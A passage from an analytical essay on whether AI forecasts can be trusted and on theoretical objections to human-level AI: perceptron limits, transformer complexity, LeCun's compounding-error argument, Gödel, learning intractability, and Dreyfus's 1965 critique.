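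Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI forecasters lack the kinds of evidence that insurers and astronomers use. Insurers have data on thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics. Forecasters have compared AI with the industrial revolution, animal extinctions and deadly accidents, but these comparisons don't help much in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

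That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12 percent or more. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions, was 0.38 percent.

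A good record on other questions may not help either, because scoring rules barely detect some errors about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Their average scores would hardly differ. With a floor of ε, the difference is proportional to ε² under logarithmic scoring, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily, and to ε³ under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows as the inverse square of that difference:

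N ~ 1/ε⁴ (logarithmic) and N ~ 1/ε⁶ (Brier)

With ε = 0.01, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

These figures assume the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, as in a tournament, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, and most of the noise cancels out. The number of forecasts needed then falls to roughly 100,000 under either rule. That is still far more long-range forecasts than anybody will ever score, so the conclusion holds for very small risks.

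This objection applies much less to the date of human-level AI, since hardly anyone debating that date is arguing about a one-in-a-million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, and would trust someone who had predicted earlier milestones well. They worry, though, that a question precise enough to score may no longer be the one people care about. More than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus together gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because Metaculus had defined parity by performance in graduate exams. They thought such performance could not even show whether AI would replace workers.

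### Long-range forecasts on other subjects

If nobody has a record of forecasting human-level AI, records on other subjects might show whether people can see decades ahead. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such evidence in 2019 for the funder Open Philanthropy, and found it difficult to learn much from old forecasts. Some were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which gave no criteria for what would count as one. Others were precise, but the statistics needed to check them were missing or inconsistent.

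Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. A forecaster who was right half the time did well if they claimed 50 percent confidence, but badly if they claimed 90 percent. And most studies had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people, to show whether the questions were hard. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but its results were also hard to learn from, partly for the same reasons.

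These problems also matter for two more favourable reviews. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and judged them quite accurate overall. They found large differences between forecasts about information technology and those about weapons and other physical technology. Muehlhauser says their study has many of the limitations he describes. Holden Karnofsky (2022) used scores compiled by Arb Research to assess the forecasts of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He thought their record looked respectable overall, although Heinlein's was clearly the weakest. These writers are famous partly because some of their predictions came true, so they may not be typical.

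*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) contains the most careful evidence. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, as well as questions about secession and changes to national borders. Some were specialists in the subject and the rest were highly educated generalists. They had about a minute for each country.

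By 2022 Tetlock and colleagues could score all these forecasts. They mainly used the Brier score:

(*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The table compares the forecasters with a rule that always predicts no change.

| Subject | Years ahead | Cases that changed | "No change" rule | Generalists | Specialists |
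|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, but even at 25 years both groups beat the rule. They also beat a harder rule that used the true frequency of change, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Specialists in nuclear weapons did best. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases in which a country declared itself a nuclear power, and 9 percent to the others. Specialists had no advantage on questions about borders.

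So some people can see decades ahead on at least some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects with known warning signs to give forecasters a chance, and admit to "loading the methodological dice". The results on nuclear weapons depend on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. A specialist in 1997 could see which governments had weapons programmes and knew what a bomb required. A forecaster of human-level AI doesn't know what the successful design will require, and progress in AI is fast.

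Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the engineering behind a bomb is much better understood than the politics behind a new border. If the analogy holds for AI, expertise should help more with the parts of a forecast that rest on well-understood engineering, such as the cost of a robot's motors, than with predicting when someone will discover a new learning method. None of the questions concerned technology of that kind, so this is only an analogy.

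### Wider uncertainty for both sides

If long-range forecasts of AI are unreliable, forecasters should spread their probabilities over a wider range of dates. This weakens confident predictions of "not for decades" as well as "by 2031".

The table shows how accepting the argument about feedback changes the forecasts of two invented forecasters. The sceptic's median for human-level AI is 40 years away, and the enthusiast's is five. Both start with a narrow range, and accepting the argument triples the spread without moving the median. The waiting times follow a lognormal distribution, like most of Lifland and Jurkovic's gaps.

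| Forecaster | 80 percent range | Within 10 years | More than 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, narrow | 24–67 years | 0.03% | 96% |
| Sceptic, wide | 9–186 years | 12% | 72% |
| Enthusiast, narrow | 3–8 years | 96% | 0.03% |
| Enthusiast, wide | 1–23 years | 72% | 12% |

The sceptic can no longer dismiss the next ten years, nor the enthusiast a wait of more than twenty. They still disagree about the median, because an argument about how badly people forecast cannot settle where it should be. For that, they need evidence about AI, including how widely each technical objection applies.

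Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether people raise their estimates enough as the period gets longer. If an event has a constant chance *f* in each period, its chance over *n* periods is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A 10 percent chance every five years becomes 41 percent over 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10 percent or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula requires. Critics of AI could easily make the same mistake. Someone who allows a 10 percent chance that researchers will overcome a limit in the next five years, and sees no reason for that chance to fall, can't also say the limit will probably last fifty years, because the chance of overcoming it by then is 65 percent. To keep the chance below 10 percent over 25 years, a critic has to put it at about 2 percent in each five-year period, and it takes a strong argument to justify that estimate when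 nobody can forecast insights.

In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, nobody can be confident that restricting its development is unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor had already partly answered this in the essay. They argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their risk estimates. This principle is about who should bear the burden of proof, and it can hold whether the risk is high or low.

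*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, nevertheless predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy. It declines to give probabilities, but it calls its scenario the median outcome, which is a claim about probability. It also relies on past cases. Factories, for example, took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work.

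Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently use past cases here while rejecting them for extinction, since there have been several general-purpose technologies and no extinctions caused by AI. But their argument assumes that AI is like electricity and the internet, which their opponents deny. An AI that could redesign the factory itself might not have to wait for managers to learn how. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that safety rules, real-world testing and organisations' habits would still slow it down. Those are good reasons to expect delay, but they don't show that it would last for decades.

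In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan kept their economic forecast but accepted that AI can do more. In May, in their newsletter, now called *AI as Normal Technology*, they still considered rapid and widespread job losses unlikely. A day later, in a post with three colleagues, they examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They criticised Google for not releasing the code or the instructions, which ran to thousands of lines, but counted the experiment as part of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no help.

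## Mathematical limits and which designs they cover

Mathematics partly avoids the problem of unreliable judgement. A theorem about what a machine can compute does not depend on anyone's track record, and a correct proof from 1969 will still be correct in 2050. But a theorem covers only the machines that meet its assumptions. Anyone who applies it to later designs is also predicting that engineers will keep the features it depends on, and that prediction is no more reliable than other forecasts of technology.

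A few objections would avoid this difficulty if they were sound, because they are meant to cover every machine, or every machine that learns. A useful check is whether they would also rule out the human brain, which shows that general intelligence is possible.

### One layer and many

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, recognises patterns by weighted voting. In *Perceptrons* (1969), the MIT researchers Minsky and Papert illustrated the idea with pebbles on a seesaw. Seven points along the seesaw are numbered from 1 to 7, and a pebble at point *i* has a weight of *i* − 4, so pebbles count for more the further they are from the middle. The seesaw tips to the right if the pebbles' weights add up to more than zero. Similarly, a threshold unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

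One such unit cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are *a* and *b*, they have to meet four conditions:

- Both inputs off, output 0: 0 ≤ θ
- First input on, output 1: *a* > θ
- Second input on, output 1: *b* > θ
- Both inputs on, output 0: *a* + *b* ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so *a* + *b* must be greater than θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all the conditions.

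Adding a second unit solves the problem. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives an example with one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output. The hidden unit has weights of +1 and +1 and a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives both inputs with weights of +1 and the hidden unit's output with a weight of −2.

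| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Minsky and Papert studied how much of a picture the simple units in a larger machine must examine. Each unit examines part of the picture, and a threshold unit compares a weighted sum of their outputs with a threshold. For parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of points are black, at least one unit must examine every point. Suppose that no unit examines more than *k* of the *n* points. Parity depends only on the number of black points, *m*, so averaging the weights over all rearrangements of the points gives an equivalent machine whose sum is a polynomial in *m* of degree *k* or less. This polynomial must be above the threshold when *m* is odd and below it when *m* is even, so it crosses the threshold *n* times as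 *m* goes from 0 to *n*. A polynomial of degree *k* can cross a fixed level at most *k* times, so *k* must be at least *n*. Exclusive-or is parity for two points.

Their theorem about connectedness has a similar structure. The machine must determine whether all the parts of a figure join up, and each simple unit covers only a small area. Take a long, disconnected figure that becomes connected if someone redraws either its left end or its right end, but is disconnected again if they redraw both. Redrawing either end alone must raise the total above the threshold. Since no unit covers both ends, redrawing both adds the two increases together and raises the total even further. The machine therefore wrongly classes the last figure as connected. A machine of this kind can recognise whether a figure is convex using units that each cover only three points, even though the two problems seem about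 equally hard.

Both theorems depend on limits that Minsky and Papert placed on the simple units. They explained that without some restriction there would be no theory, because a single unit could do the whole task and pass on the answer. Rumelhart and colleagues also credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough hidden layer, with the right connections, can support any mapping from inputs to outputs.

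Minsky and Papert doubted that research on such networks would be productive. Rosenblatt's group had a simple learning rule for a single layer that was guaranteed to find suitable weights if any existed, but nobody had an equally powerful rule for hidden units. Near the end of the book, Minsky and Papert reported their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. The judgement was an opinion about future research and did not follow from any of the theorems.

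Many readers did not separate the opinion from the proofs and concluded that neural networks were a dead end. Papert later retold the story as a fable in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many*. In it, symbolic AI is a jealous sister who wants to keep Lord DARPA's research funds for herself, and two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, try to kill her rival with a book "purporting to prove that neural nets could never fill their promise". Minsky and Papert themselves blamed the field's decline on the lack of a better learning rule.

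Rumelhart and colleagues supplied such a rule in 1985. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually makes no difference to the output, and a learning program cannot tell which way to adjust it. They replaced the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, *f*. Each weight then changes in proportion to the signal that passes through it and to an error term, δ, for the unit that receives the signal. For an output unit, with target *t* and actual output *o*, the error term is:

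δ = (*t* − *o*) × *f* ′(total input)

Hidden units have no target of their own. Their error terms come from the units they feed into:

δ<sub>hidden</sub> = *f* ′(total input) × Σ (δ of each later unit × weight of the connection to it)

The program works backwards from the output, layer by layer, hence the name backpropagation. In one run, a network learned exclusive-or after 558 passes through the four input patterns. In hundreds of runs on this problem, training got stuck only twice. The group also trained networks on parity with two to eight inputs. With four inputs, one network needed 2,825 presentations of each of the sixteen patterns.

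The parity networks do not contradict the 1969 theorem, because every hidden unit is connected to every input, as the theorem requires. Rumelhart and colleagues dropped the assumption that each unit is connected to only a small part of the picture, and showed that the resulting network could still learn. In a typical solution, the first hidden unit turns on if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on, and they feed into the output with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. With three inputs on, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with four it is 0.

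They had not shown that it could learn anything large, and they acknowledged that they could not guarantee a solution for every solvable problem. Minsky and Papert kept to their view in the expanded edition of 1988, predicting that a uniform network trained by gradually reducing its errors would fail on problems of realistic size. Today's LLMs are large, fairly uniform networks trained in that way. The theorems still hold after more than fifty years, but Minsky and Papert's judgement about later designs was wrong twice. The theorems also contained no information about timing. A learning rule that people found convincing came sixteen years after the book, although everyone involved knew from the start that more layers would be enough in principle.

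### Transformers and written steps

Some of the same mathematics applies to LLMs. A transformer generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer compares many parts of the text at once. A longer text therefore adds more work in parallel, but it doesn't increase the number of steps the model can take one after another for each token.

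Complexity theorists compare such models to circuits. The class TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates can take majority votes, much like a perceptron. Each operation in a transformer is a weighted sum, a comparison or something similar, and a few layers of these gates can reproduce it as long as the numbers don't have too many digits. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can therefore reproduce a transformer with a fixed number of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews the field and finds that essentially all known results place transformers that answer without intermediate steps inside TC<sup>0</sup>.

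Parity is in this class, because the counting network above needs only two layers for any number of inputs. Tracking a long chain of changes is probably outside it. Suppose five cups each cover a different object, and a list gives *n* swaps. A person can find where every object ends up by working through the list in order, but a transformer that answers at once has the same number of layers for a million swaps as for ten. Complexity theorists generally believe that no circuit in TC<sup>0</sup> can solve this problem for every *n*. This suggests that LLMs cannot carry out long calculations of this kind when they answer at once.

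That conclusion depends on the model answering at once. If it writes down where the objects are after each swap, it can use what it has written to produce the next line, and every line gets a fresh pass through all the layers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result, the gain depends on how many steps the model writes, and with a polynomial number it can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Other researchers found that written steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve inherently serial problems even when it stores numbers with limited precision.

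The later results that *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* collects give a scale:

| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About *n* | Every problem solvable in time *n*, but none that needs more than about *n*² |
| Some power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
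| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

A few steps therefore add little. For an input of a million tokens, log *n* is only about 20. If the model also stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, a chain of that length leaves it in an even smaller class, AC<sup>0</sup>. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that this class does not include parity. With *n* steps, the model can easily compute parity by reading one token at a time and writing "odd" or "even" for the total so far.

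These theorems are about idealised models. Some use a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that relates parts of the text, and the results in the last two rows of the table require room for very long notes, which real models don't have. The theorems also show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The hidden layers Minsky and Papert discussed had the same problem until backpropagation provided a way to train them.

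The limit on models that answer at once is idealised too, because it concerns inputs of unlimited length. Swaps can be combined in pairs, so 1,000 of them reduce to a single rearrangement in ten rounds (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024). If each round takes a few layers, a model with a hundred layers may have enough depth to handle 1,000 swaps without writing anything down. A design that provably fails on long enough inputs may therefore still work on the inputs people care about.

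When Merrill and Sabharwal published their proof, developers were already getting around this limit by having models write out their reasoning, and since 2024 they have trained models to do so at length. A critic who had proved in 2020 that a transformer could not follow a long chain of steps in one pass would have been right about that design but wrong about LLMs five years later, which still used transformers but wrote out the steps. Similarly, hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers at a glance, but most adults can do it on paper.

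### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun's best-known objection to LLMs is a formula about reliability. LLMs are autoregressive, which means that they generate each token from the ones before it. LeCun takes *e* to be the probability that any one token leads out of the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *e* is 0.01 and the answer has 1,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 23,000. The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces LeCun's post making this argument. He argued that training could reduce *e* but not eliminate the problem, and that a solution would have to make LLMs stop being autoregressive without losing their fluency. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still held this view in September 2025.

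Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if the error rate per token, *e*, is 1 percent, and about every 700 if it is 0.1 percent. The algebra is not in dispute, but the formula assumes that the error rate is the same for every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent*. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might instead correct itself as it went along.

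*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tested directly whether errors are independent, as LeCun assumes. Models wrote biographies, and the paper measured how strongly an error in one fact was correlated with errors in the facts that followed. For the next fact, the coefficient was 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 0.10 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, where 0 would mean no correlation. For facts further on, it was close to zero. These results support LeCun's assumption that errors are nearly independent, but they also count against his third assumption, because a wrong date did not make the rest of the biography wrong.

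*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a stronger connection, though it looked at all the preceding text, while the first study looked at neighbouring facts. Models were more accurate early in a long answer than later, and the correctness of everything written so far was the best independent predictor of whether the next part would be correct. When the researchers altered the earlier text, adding errors did more harm than removing errors did good. This result is worse for LLMs than LeCun's formula in one respect, because it implies that *e* rises after a mistake, but it doesn't show that a model can't recover from one.

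The assumption of a constant error rate has its own critics. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors concentrate in a small number of key tokens, on which the coherence of the whole answer depends, while grammar and context make the others almost certain. If an answer has *k* key tokens, the formula becomes:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*<sub>key</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>other</sub>)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

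Concentrating the errors in a few key tokens does not by itself make a correct answer more likely. Suppose that an answer of 1,000 tokens has 50 key tokens with an error rate of 2 percent, and that the others are always right. The chance of a correct answer is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or 36 percent, about the same as in LeCun's formula with the same average error rate. The results can differ for longer answers. If an answer is ten times as long, the chance falls to 0.004 percent with ten times as many key tokens, but only to 13 percent with twice as many. The argument therefore depends on how many difficult decisions a longer task adds, which must vary a great deal between tasks.

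The assumption that errors are permanent does the most work. Miranda suggests an alternative in which a model is either on track or off track and has some chance of recovering at each step. With a chance *a* of going off track and a chance *r* of getting back, the long-run probability of being on track is:

*r* / (*a* + *r*)

If *a* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.1, the chance of ending on track is 91 percent, and it hardly changes whether the task has 1,000 steps or a million. If *r* is 0.001, it falls to 9 percent. Miranda proposes fitting this model and LeCun's to real success rates but reports no results. This model gives the chance of ending on track, while LeCun's gives the chance of never making a mistake. The first is more relevant to a program or a proof, where the writer can delete a bad line before anyone uses the result.

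The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, is a good example. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean. If each line had even a one in a million chance of containing an error that nobody fixed, the chance that the whole proof was correct would have been about one in 24 million. It was correct because Lean rejects faulty steps, so Claude and Levent Alpöge could find and repair them. LeCun could fairly reply that an LLM with a proof checker isn't the system he described, but then his objection applies only to LLMs that have no means of checking their work, and developers can add such means without changing the LLM's basic design.

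*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a more recent formal argument, keeps the exponential decline but is more lenient than LeCun's formula. It accepts an answer as long as the total error stays within a budget, and it counts drift only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it can't get back to the right answer. It still assumes that errors add up, so a later step can't cancel an earlier error. Long tasks are hard where that assumption holds, but if a model can go back and revise, the bound applies only to its first draft.

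LeCun's formula applies to any process with many steps and no way to correct mistakes, not just to LLMs. It would even apply to a person writing a book one word after another, but people finish books because they reread and revise. The formula therefore doesn't show that autoregressive systems are doomed. A successor that was not autoregressive wouldn't escape it either, because any machine that takes a thousand irreversible actions, each with a 1 percent chance of ruining the task, will almost always fail. The formula is a sound warning about irreversible steps, but a poor reason to expect one family of designs to fail. The evidence so far also goes against its prediction for LLMs, since the length of the tasks AI agents can finish has kept doubling every few months.

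### Gödel's theorem

Lucas meant his 1961 argument to apply to every design. It rests on the Gödel sentence, a true statement that a consistent formal system cannot prove. Lucas thought people could recognise this sentence as true and machines could not. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

According to Armstrong and colleagues, Lucas's argument depends on a hidden assumption that a real program resembles an ideal formal system more closely than it resembles a person. Neither people nor real programs can instantly prove everything that follows from what they accept. People can also hold inconsistent beliefs and still reason. An LLM contradicts itself and makes arithmetic mistakes, so it is a poor match for the ideal system.

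The comparison is also incomplete, because a person can know that the Gödel sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent. Without that knowledge, they can say only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. People may have good grounds to believe that a simple system is consistent, but nobody has such grounds for a system as complicated as a human mind. A well-known reply to Lucas uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, and few people would conclude from this that he lacked a mind.

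If a computer could in principle simulate the physical processes in a brain, then Gödel's theorem applies to the brain as much as to any program, and a machine could do whatever people do when they recognise a Gödel sentence. Penrose accepted this and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate, which he looked for in a future theory of quantum gravity. His position is consistent, but it depends on a speculative claim about physics that Gödel's theorem does not support. The less probable someone finds that claim, the less the argument should affect their forecast.

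Even if Lucas were right, it is unclear what machines would be unable to do. Armstrong and colleagues point out that his conclusion puts no limit on how well a machine performs. They draw from it a much weaker testable prediction, that advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. A Gödelian limit should show first in mathematics, where machines are now proving theorems that people had failed to prove for generations. Those theorems do have formal proofs, so this doesn't refute Lucas, but it suggests that a machine can be extremely good at mathematics without the ability he says it lacks.

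Armstrong and colleagues treat another general argument in the same way. Bruce Edmonds used the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems, to show that no intelligence can outperform the rest in every circumstance. His result still allows a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, because those situations are a tiny and unusual part of all the possible ones. It therefore doesn't rule out general AI, though it may seem to.

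### Learning human behaviour from examples

In the most recent of these general arguments, Iris van Rooij and five colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that creating human-like or human-level AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any power of the problem's size. Guerzhoy (2024) sets out their reasoning and rejects it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*.

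Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. Her task is to find a program of limited length that behaves acceptably. The standard is very low. If *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* the set of acceptable ones in situation *s*, a random guess succeeds with probability |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*|. Her program only has to satisfy:

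P(acceptable behaviour) ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε

The margin ε can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some power of the size of the situation. If even this task were intractable, real engineers, who have worse data and higher standards, would seem unable to succeed.

The proof relates Dr. Ingenia's task to a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives labelled examples and must decide whether a short program labels all of them correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. They are promised that one of the two is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method of learning, they could run it on the examples and see whether it found a program that beat chance. That would solve the intractable problem quickly, so she can't have such a method.

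Guerzhoy traces the flaw to the word "examples". The argument works only if Dr. Ingenia's method can learn from examples produced by any efficient process. That includes processes designed to be unlearnable, such as a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards from the output. The paper's informal description is about examples of human behaviour, which are far more orderly. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have a regular structure. A method could learn from these even if it failed on scrambled data. The proof establishes that some efficiently generated patterns can't be learned efficiently, which computer scientists had known in broad terms since the 1980s.

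He supports this by showing that the same reasoning leads to absurd conclusions. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace human-like AI with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and "prove" that this is intractable too, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same proof would even cover telling whether an image is darker or lighter than a medium grey. Guerzhoy compares the error to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a class that is hard in general, when many puzzles in that class are easy.

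He considers how someone might repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include unlearnable patterns. But people have limited working memory and usually do long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include the paper, and the problem may no longer be interesting if they don't. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key they never see, but this hardly counts against human-level AI. A repaired proof would also need to define human behaviour mathematically and account for a learning system's built-in tendencies, which can make a hard problem easy. Convolutional networks, for instance, suit photographs because of how their connections are arranged.

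Guerzhoy has shown only that the intractability of learning human behaviour is unproved. He does not claim that the task is tractable, and he agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. Their theorem therefore does little to settle whether learning human behaviour is tractable.

The brain is a less direct test here than for Gödel's theorem, because van Rooij and her colleagues could accept that a brain, or a program equivalent to one, is possible and still hold that nobody can find such a program by learning from examples. Children are a harder case for them, because children learn human behaviour largely by watching and taking part. If the theorem applied to every learner and to the actual data, children could not do this either. The natural answer is that evolution has given children brains suited to the task. An engineer would call this a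 built-in tendency, and Minsky and Papert wrote in 1969 that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure".

The question then is how hard it is to find the right structure. Evolution found it, which shows that the search can succeed, but it took several billion years and an enormous number of organisms. Engineers have advantages that evolution lacked, including being able to study brains and copy what already works. There is no theorem yet about how much time those advantages save.

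## What became of past objections to AI software

Most objections to AI have been based on observed failures rather than theorems, so proof can't settle which AI systems they apply to. But the historical record can show how long they lasted and what ended them. If objections are mostly about the AI designs of their time, as Erdil supposes, they should fail when those designs change, whereas many should last for decades if they point to hard problems, as Brooks supposes.

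### Dreyfus on the programs of 1965

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared such predictions with the results. A chess program that Simon had helped write had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and two of the field's most respected researchers had become deeply pessimistic.

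Dreyfus thought programs lacked three abilities that people use without noticing. One is awareness at the fringes of attention. A chess player sees that a rook is undefended without checking every piece, and only then works through the moves. Another is a sense of what matters. Simon and his colleagues had a program that planned proofs in logic, but before it ran they had sorted its twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones, so they supplied the insight themselves.

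The last ability is tolerance of ambiguity. Dreyfus took his example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the story continues, "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, because nobody could supply it with every fact that might matter, and a program that had them all could not search them.

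These were fair objections to symbolic AI. Dreyfus extended them to all digital computers because he thought a digital machine has to treat the world as a set of separate, explicit facts. A program that bets on horses, for example, might need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, or that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. If it checks every such possibility, it never finishes, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss what decides the race. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could not handle everyday language or recognise distorted patterns, and could manage chess only to a small extent. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that in the long run researchers would need "non-digital automata".

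All three limits lasted for decades. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second. It counted out moves, the method Dreyfus had thought hopeless, on a far larger scale. Software couldn't recognize varied photographs until deep learning in 2012, or handle ambiguous everyday language until about 2020, when LLMs did so without being given a list of facts about pens and toy boxes.

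Dreyfus went wrong in reasoning from how the machine works to how its programs must work. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who hoped for a computer that would work with patterns and "vague similarities" and whose individual components would have no easily described function. A neural network fits that description well, yet it runs on ordinary digital chips. Every number in it is exact, but no single number stands for a fact about pens. Dreyfus also reported a complaint by two pattern-recognition researchers that no program could invent the features it looked for, and he suspected that the real difficulty lay deeper. Learning such features from examples turned out to be a large part of the answer.

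In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguished AI that manipulates symbols from AI that simulates neurons and takes learning as its model of intelligence. Hubert's 1965 conclusion would have been much stronger with that distinction.

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues described Dreyfus as an intelligent outsider with no background in AI whose predictions were far better than those of the experts who organised the Dartmouth project. They judged that he was often "right for the right reasons" and that his main fault was to push his predictions to extremes. As evidence against him, they cited computers that could win at chess and Jeopardy! and translate most passages understandably. That evidence looks modest now, and the case against his claim about digital machines is overwhelming. Their praise for his reasons also needs qualifying, because he gave a good account of how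 people play chess, but Deep Blue won without playing that way. His accurate description of what people do didn't show what a machine needed.

### Forecasts drawn from Searle's Chinese room

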